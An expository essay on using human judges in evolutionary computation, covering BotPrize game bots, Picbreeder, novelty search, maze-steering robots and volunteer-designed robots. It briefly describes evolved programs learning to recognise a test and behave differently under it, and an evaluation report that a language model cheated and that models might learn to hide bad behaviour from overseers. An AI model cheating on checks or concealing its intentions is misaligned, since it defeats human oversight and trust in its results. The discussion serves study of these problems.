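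One of them scored 52.2%, as its programmer, Mihai Polceanu, reports in *MirrorBot*. The other, UT^2 from the University of Texas, scored 51.9%. The human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012).

These percentages come from very few judgements. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* lists 27 for UT^2 and 23 for MirrorBot, so the winning scores were 14 out of 27 and 12 out of 23. Either bot would have missed the grand prize with one fewer "human" tag. Miikkulainen said that the result was not a fluke, and UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest the month before. Still, there were too few judgements to establish that the bots seemed more human than the people did. The judges did, however, mistake human players for bots more often than not.

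Neither bot was developed through selection by human judges. UT^2's fighting behaviour evolved, but on three computed objectives, which were to deal as much damage as possible, take as little as possible and avoid hitting walls. A bot that evolves only to eliminate its enemies develops perfect aim, which gives it away as a program. The programmers therefore made UT^2's aim worse when it moved fast or shot from far away, and evolution worked within those limits. When the bot explored the map or got stuck, it replayed recorded movements of human players.

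MirrorBot copied people directly. According to Polceanu, Mora and colleagues in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, it looked for an opponent who wasn't attacking it, recorded how that opponent moved, aimed and jumped, and repeated these actions after a delay about as long as a human reaction. A judge might therefore have seen a slightly late copy of her own behaviour. The contest shows that people can mistake a bot for a person, but because Polceanu had adjusted MirrorBot's rules by hand over a long period, it doesn't show how quickly selection by human judges would produce such a bot.

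The judges may have judged less well because they were also playing. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues argue in *Assessing Believability* that people can't concentrate on judging while they play, and that judging changes how they play. In the 2010 contest, one person concentrated so hard on the judging game that the others rated him less human than every bot. The low human average in 2012 may have had a similar cause.

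### Watching compared with playing

Togelius and colleagues tested human judges with a version of Super Mario Bros. Sixty people at a games show watched short videos of six players, one of them human, and said after each whether a person or a computer was playing. For the human, 22 viewers said "human", 32 said "computer" and 6 were undecided. The most convincing bot got 17 "human" votes, although its makers had designed it to play well rather than to seem human. The viewers did recognise the crudest bot, which jumped constantly as it ran and got no "human" votes. The test included only one human player, who was skilled, so it can't show how well people would recognise ordinary players.

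In the 2014 BotPrize, opponents and people watching videos judged the same ten players, so the two sets of judgements can be compared directly. The figures are average humanness ratings.

| Players | Rated by opponents | Rated by video viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Four humans | 16.6% | 68.0% |
| Six bots | 12.8% | 63.6% |
| MirrorBot alone | 20.2% | 73.3% |
| NizorBot alone | 11.8% | 70.6% |

Viewers were much more likely than opponents to call any player human, but they were no better at telling people from bots. Pairing each of the four humans with each of the six bots gives 24 pairs. In the published scores, opponents rated the human above the bot in 16 pairs and viewers did so in 15, while guessing would give about 12. Opponents rated MirrorBot above all four humans, and viewers rated it above three of them.

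This is a small test of a single quality, so it doesn't show that interaction is useless in general. Interaction helps most when the judge can set up a test that a pretender would fail. For example, a rater who could pull the ball away from the robot hand would find out at once whether the hand was holding it. A player in a gunfight has little time to run such tests.

Viewers rate agents as far more human than opponents do, so a designer who uses both kinds of judge should only compare agents rated by the same kind. The setting also affects how human a player seems. Polceanu and colleagues found that even people looked like bots on a low-gravity map, where everyone spent most of the time gliding through the air.

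### Showing measurements to the rater

A person can use scores to decide which agents to watch. Krcah was surprised when his jumpers' scores rose nearly tenfold, and when he watched them he saw that they were somersaulting. The score alone had rewarded this, and someone who watched only a few ordinary jumpers would have missed it. A designer can review the agents with the highest scores and any whose scores rise suddenly.

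Beside the video, the screen could show raters how many fingers are touching the ball. This should help more than showing the fitness score, because a rater who sees a high score may assume that the agent has done well. Raters also need to know what the measurement leaves out. The finger count would correct their impression of the robot hand, but a stress reading of zero would only have confirmed the mistaken impression of Feldt's aircraft.

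### A computed score with a human veto

A program can also choose a shortlist and leave a person to reject the cheats. Suppose 10 agents in a population of 1,000 cheat, and all 10 outscore every honest agent. If the program shortlists the top 20, half are cheats. A person who rejects nine of the ten cheats and none of the honest agents leaves one cheat among 11 parents. At ten seconds per agent, checking the shortlist takes just over three minutes, compared with nearly three hours for the whole population. But the surviving cheat is one the person failed to recognise, so after a few generations its descendants could fill most of the shortlist.

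The evolution of NizorBot, the runner-up among the bots in 2014, combined a computed score with a person's judgement. Each bot's genome had 26 numbers in six blocks, which controlled traits such as its choice of weapons and how much risk it took. The program scored each bot in a fight against a standard opponent. At some points, an expert player watched a video of the best bot and marked the features that looked human. The algorithm then froze the corresponding blocks and evolved only the rest. The division of labour was similar, although the expert protected good features instead of rejecting bad bots.

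Even this bot's fitness function had a loophole. The first part of the score was kills minus deaths if a bot had at least as many kills as deaths, and kills divided by deaths otherwise. A bot with ten kills and ten deaths got 0, while a bot with ten kills and eleven deaths got 0.91. Other parts of the score rewarded damage and collecting shields, so an extra death didn't always raise the total, and Polceanu and colleagues report no bot that exploited the loophole. An expert watching a video probably wouldn't notice a single unnecessary death.

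NizorBot's results suggest that it had evolved to suit the way the expert saw it. Video viewers found it more human than the average bot, but opponents found it slightly less human than average. Another bot in the contest showed the same pattern even more strongly, so the difference may be due to chance. Polceanu and colleagues also point out that NizorBot wasn't designed for interaction. They didn't compare it with a bot evolved on the score alone or on the expert's judgement alone, so its good result doesn't show that combining the two was responsible.

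Agents can evolve to get round a veto, as Charles Ofria found with a population of small self-copying programs. Lehman and colleagues report that he wanted to stop these agents from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he tested the mutant alone and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but later rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the agents had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. Certain tasks sped up copying, and when Ofria varied the inputs, the agents evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time, so many passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any agent as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors. His veto was automatic, but a person who sees agents only during a test has the same weakness.

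METR has a related worry that language models might learn to hide bad behaviour. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough to be detected, and it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because punishing bad intentions there could teach a model to conceal them. A designer who evolves agents can likewise keep one source of evidence out of selection, such as a side camera or the record of what the hand touched, and use it only to check agents the judges have approved. If she starts selecting on that evidence too, she will need another independent check.

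## Whether human judges find what a fixed objective misses

A fitness function that rewards closeness to a goal can fail even when no agent exploits it, because it may give low scores to the intermediate agents that lead to the goal. A person can keep an agent that looks promising even if its score is poor. People have bred pictures that an automated search for the same pictures could not find. However, part of their advantage may come from having no fixed goal, and a program can also search without one.

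### How a score leads to a dead end

Suppose simulated robots start 10 metres from a goal, behind a U-shaped wall whose open side faces them. One robot drives into the U and stops against the wall, 2 metres from the goal. Another heads for the end of the wall and runs out of time 9 metres from the goal. A fitness function that rewards closeness gives the robot in the U the higher score. But that robot has to back out before it can get any closer, and mutants that start to back out score lower than their parent. The other robot only has to keep going, but its descendants will probably die out within a few generations, leaving the whole population stuck in the U.

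This is an example of deception. The designer could instead reward progress along the route around the wall, but she would have to know the route. She can get it from a plan of the maze, but walking has no such plan.

A program can also escape the dead end by ignoring the goal. In novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, an agent scores well by behaving unlike earlier agents. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, give the score as

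ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

which is the average distance between behaviour x and the k behaviours most like it. In a maze, the behaviour is usually just the place where the robot ends up. Once many robots have stopped inside the U, another one there scores close to zero, while a robot near the end of the wall scores well. Somebody still has to decide which differences in behaviour count, but nobody has to judge the robots.

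### Pictures bred by volunteers

Much of the evidence about human judges comes from the picture-breeding website Picbreeder, which opened in 2007. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that each picture's genome is a small neural network. The network takes each point's coordinates and distance from the centre and calculates how the point should look. Some neurons calculate bell curves, which tend to produce symmetry, and others calculate waves, which produce repetition. The evolutionary algorithm, called NEAT, starts with tiny networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, so the pictures can become more detailed.

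A user sees 15 pictures and picks one or more as parents of the next 15. She can publish a picture she likes, and anyone else can continue breeding from it, so many people can share the work without agreeing on a direction. The average published picture took 20 generations in its final session, which is the upper end of Takagi's limit for one person, and 151 generations in total, counting the sessions that produced its ancestors.

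By August 2010, users had published over 7,500 pictures, including recognisable faces, fish and birds. The site had no common goal, and people who arrived with a goal of their own often got frustrated. Novices who followed whatever appealed to them frequently bred a picture they liked within 10 to 30 generations, often starting from another user's picture.

Most of the 763 top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated. This suggests that an algorithm breeding only from top-rated pictures would have missed many of the later ones. But a picture needed at least three ratings to qualify, and the average picture received 1.4, so some of the parents may have failed to qualify only because few people rated them. The collection also reflects the tastes of a small group. Ten users published more than half of the top-rated pictures, and one user published over 2,500 pictures in total.

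### Making the pictures a target

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a program could find six Picbreeder pictures again. They kept the site's genomes and its NEAT algorithm but replaced the user with a fitness function that compared each picture with the target. They measured the brightness of every point and how it differed from neighbouring points. Fitness was

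1 − E²,

where E is the average of 1 − e^(−5d) over all these measurements, and d is the difference between the picture and the target on one of them. A perfect copy scores 1, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley also raised the population from 15 to 150 and gave each target 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The table gives averages for the successful runs, with network size as the number of functions (neurons, inputs and outputs) and connections.

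| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Generations when targeted | Original network | Network when targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 9 and 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 25 and 75 | – |
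| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 23 and 57 | – |

The line of pictures that led to the skull on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15 pictures each, or about 1,100 in total. The automated runs tested about 90 million pictures without finding it. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to deception, meaning that the objective steers the search away from the pictures that lead to the target. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users kept these pictures because they liked them. A fitness function that measured resemblance to a skull more accurately would have given them even lower scores. In the one run that found the eye, the intermediate pictures did look like the target, and the search took about 400 times as many generations as the original.

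The fitness function had some use for comparing pictures. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and let the program evolve only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

The comparison favours the volunteers, though, because the 74 generations cover only the line that led to the skull. By 2010 users had made over 155,000 selections, most of which led to other pictures, and nobody had asked them for a skull. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets afterwards, from pictures that people had already found. In a fair comparison, people would also have to breed a target chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley expect people to fail at this too, calling it virtually impossible even for a human to breed the skull again from scratch. Their experiment is therefore better evidence against fixed targets than for human judgement.

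The network sizes are also hard to interpret. Woolley and Stanley argue that a target rewards small improvements to parts of the picture, each of which adds a bit of structure, so the network becomes a patchwork. But the successful runs also lasted hundreds or thousands of times longer than the original breeding, which gave NEAT many more chances to add structure. The ten failed skull networks that the paper shows are instead smaller than the original, with 22 to 29 connections compared with 57, so they may have been too small to draw a skull.

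### Two networks that draw the same skull

A fixed target can produce the skull if the search works differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the bred skull's network into regular layers without changing what it calculates. They then built a second network with the same layout and random connection strengths, and trained it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the connections in whatever direction reduces the error. The trained network draws a skull that looks identical to the original. (Gradient descent failed when they used the original, irregular layout.)

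The two networks produce the picture in very different ways, which Kumar and his co-authors could see by drawing each neuron's output as an image. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull don't match until the final layer, and the earlier layers are a disorderly patchwork.

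They call this disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network produces the two similar sides of the skull separately instead of using the same calculation twice. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another, so a change to the mouth might also distort an eye.

The difference matters for evolution because mutation changes connections. In the bred network, changing one connection alters the height of the skull's mouth, and changing another closes one eye. In the trained network, changing any single connection only distorts the picture. The bred skull would therefore make a much better parent. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune had already studied this property in Picbreeder's networks in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017). According to Kumar and colleagues' summary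 of the findings, such networks were common on the site, and a user could, for example, change the size of an apple separately from the angle of its stem.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery made the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. People tend to like symmetry, so they may favour well-organised networks without ever seeing one. NEAT's small starting networks may have helped too, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target mattered more, because Woolley and Stanley's targeted runs also used NEAT and still produced oversized networks. But that argument rests on the three easiest pictures.

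*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses the hypothesis in causal terms. Two networks can look identical to an observer and still respond differently when someone intervenes. This describes more precisely what may be wrong with a fractured network, but it is a theoretical argument rather than another test of human selection.

Kumar and colleagues analyse only three pictures in depth, all from a set that volunteers had already found interesting, and they call the setting a toy domain. None of the networks controls an agent. If the result carried over to walkers, one connection in a bred controller might lengthen the stride of every leg at once, and evolution could adapt the walker to new terrain more easily. The pictures can't establish this, because a controller also has to respond to a moving body.

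### Steering robots through a maze

Picbreeder differed from the automated runs in two ways, since it used human judges and had no fixed target. To find out which difference matters, researchers also need a search with neither human judges nor a target. Woolley and Stanley's 2012 experiment included one, but it used behaviour instead of pictures.

The task was to evolve neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends. The robot senses nearby walls and the direction of the goal but can't see the whole maze. Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each bred five solutions to a medium maze and five to a hard one. The screen showed 12 robots at a time, each as a trail drawn on a map of the maze. The user selected the promising ones and then chose what to do with them:

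- breed from them in the ordinary way;
- run novelty search from them until it had found enough new behaviours to fill the screen;
- let a fitness function for closeness to the goal take over.

Woolley and Stanley ran the automated searches 30 times per maze. To check whether people did well only because they could see the route, they included a fitness function that rewarded progress along the route. They marked waypoints on the correct path and scored each robot n + (1 − d), where n is the number of waypoints it had passed and d is the fraction of the distance to the next waypoint that it still had to travel. A robot that has passed three waypoints and has 40% of the distance to the fourth left scores 3.6.

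| Search | Robots tested, medium maze | Robots tested, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| People with all three tools | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Fitness for following the route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Fitness for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Part of the improvement comes from giving up the goal. In the medium maze, novelty search needed 60% fewer tests than the fitness function that rewarded closeness to the goal, without any human help. People using the three tools needed 70% fewer tests than novelty search. They also took less time, about five minutes for the medium maze and seven for the hard one, even though the computer had to wait for their choices. They made only about 30 choices per solution on average.

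This is the clearest evidence that people contribute more than just the lack of a fixed goal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their judgement. Users could switch between novelty search and a fitness function based on closeness to the goal, which none of the automated searches in the table could do. They chose the fitness function for 22% of their decisions in the medium maze and 12% in the hard one. Woolley and Stanley say that their users also outperformed the published results of programs that combine novelty with closeness to the goal. A stricter test would give a program the same three tools and have it select robots either at random or using an AI judge of what is interesting.

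The sample is also smaller than 30 runs suggests, because six people did all of them. By the fifth run in the same maze, a person may have learned which trails tend to lead somewhere, whereas each automated run started from scratch. The successful networks from the human runs were simpler, averaging 0.2 hidden neurons in the medium maze compared with about 3 for the other methods. But the human runs were also shorter, so NEAT had less opportunity to add neurons.

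The people had an unusually easy job as judges because a trail on a map can show a whole trial at a glance, so they did not have to watch each robot drive. The map also showed them the dead ends. The waypoints gave the program the same route, but Woolley and Stanley argue that people also noticed subtler signs, such as a robot that looped back on itself before returning to the correct path. They expect people to have similar insight into walking, where some leg movements look promising even if the robot falls down, but their experiment didn't test this. Human direction may be more valuable in very large search spaces, where Woolley and Stanley report that novelty search can get lost.

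### Helping robots out of dead ends

Bongard, Hornby and their co-workers studied how people can help when an evolutionary search gets stuck in a dead end. One of their simulated robots was meant to swing along underneath a row of rungs, but some evolved versions climbed up between the rungs and walked along the top. Hornby and Bongard describe two ways a person can redirect the search. One is to place planks just above the rungs, so that a robot hits them when it tries to climb through. The other is to compare pairs of robots and keep choosing those that swing properly, even if they fall off before the walkers stop.

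The planks change the task, so a program can keep scoring distance without further human help. The comparisons are closer to interactive evolution, because they reward a stepping stone that the distance score ranks too low. Either way, the person has to notice that the search is stuck. That is fairly easy when a robot that should be swinging is walking, but harder when the best design so far looks reasonable and a completely different one would be better.

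In a 2013 experiment on a deceptive robot task, Bongard and Hornby combined a fitness function with a preference model. They report that the search took less wall-clock time with both than with either alone. This result favours adding human preferences to the objective over replacing it. Their later experiment with the walled-off target used simulated raters, so it can't show whether people would give equally useful advice.

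Users can also demonstrate a behaviour to the robot instead of choosing between existing ones, as in *Avoiding local optima with user demonstrations and low-level control* (Celis, Hornby and Bongard, 2013). A demonstration can contain a solution that evolution would never have shown the user, but it takes more effort than a choice, so the system stores each one and reuses it. Celis and colleagues report that their system did better than most of the automated versions in their comparison. The result is evidence for human help rather than human judgement, because the user supplied part of the solution.

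These experiments do not show how well ordinary people would do. In *Interactive Robot Simulation Environment*, Beliveau (2012) set out to show that untrained users and evolution together would produce better robots faster than either could alone. He described the research as at an early stage, in which untrained users built robots in a simulator, and his aim is not evidence that the combination works.

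### Robots designed by volunteers

*Combining Computational and Social Effort for Collaborative Problem Solving* (Wagy and Bongard, 2015) reports a larger test with untrained people. Wagy and Bongard asked unpaid volunteers from Reddit to design robots that travel as far as possible in 15 seconds. A volunteer drew a body by connecting dots on a five-by-five grid. The program turned the lines into rigid segments with joints between them, then searched for a good controller by changing which joints moved in step. Each time the volunteer clicked a button, the program tried another controller and showed how far the robot had travelled.

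The volunteers designed the bodies and decided which ones to give more attempts, but the best controller was chosen by a computed distance. Wagy and Bongard randomly assigned the volunteers to a group that could see and copy other people's robots or a group in which each person saw only their own. For comparison, an automated search used NEAT to evolve both bodies and controllers, with 100 runs at each of five settings.

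The group that shared designs grew to 947 participants and tested about 12,000 robots. Its best robot travelled 31.7 times the length of a body segment. At the best of the five settings, the best robot from an automated run of about the same size travelled 14.8 segment lengths on average. The best robot from all 500 automated runs travelled 28.0. However, there was only one sharing group, so nobody knows how much the result would vary with a different crowd.

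Sharing designs seems to have helped. Wagy and Bongard took the 30 best designs from each group of volunteers and had a program search thoroughly for good controllers for them. The shared designs then travelled 16.5 segment lengths on average, compared with 14.5 for designs by people working alone.

The volunteers and the automated search had the same objective, to maximise distance, so the volunteers' advantage can't have come from abandoning a fixed objective. The experiment therefore separates the effect of human help from the effect of having no goal more cleanly than Picbreeder does. But it doesn't show that human judgement can replace a fitness function, because it kept the fitness function and people also supplied the designs.

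Much of what people contributed may have been a preference for symmetry. Of the 30 best designs from the sharing group, 25 were perfectly symmetric, compared with one of the 30 best from the automated search. Only about two in a million possible bodies are perfectly symmetric. The volunteers seem to have brought this preference with them, because 23 of the first 30 designs by people working alone were symmetric. Wagy and Bongard built a physical version of the best robot and found that it travelled further with its symmetric controller than with random asymmetric ones.

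A designer who noticed this could program the automated search to consider only symmetric bodies. That would leave about two million bodies instead of more than a trillion, and the volunteers might lose much of their advantage. Wagy and Bongard did not try this. They acknowledge that other settings for the automated search might have changed the result, and that the best possible robot may not be symmetric.

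*EvoRobogami* (2022) tested human designs by putting them into the starting population of an evolutionary algorithm. A mixture of human and random designs worked best, and the human designs helped most when the problem was intuitive. Many people have good intuitions about bodies that move forward on land because they have seen many animals do it. Their intuitions may help less when a good solution looks like nothing they have seen.
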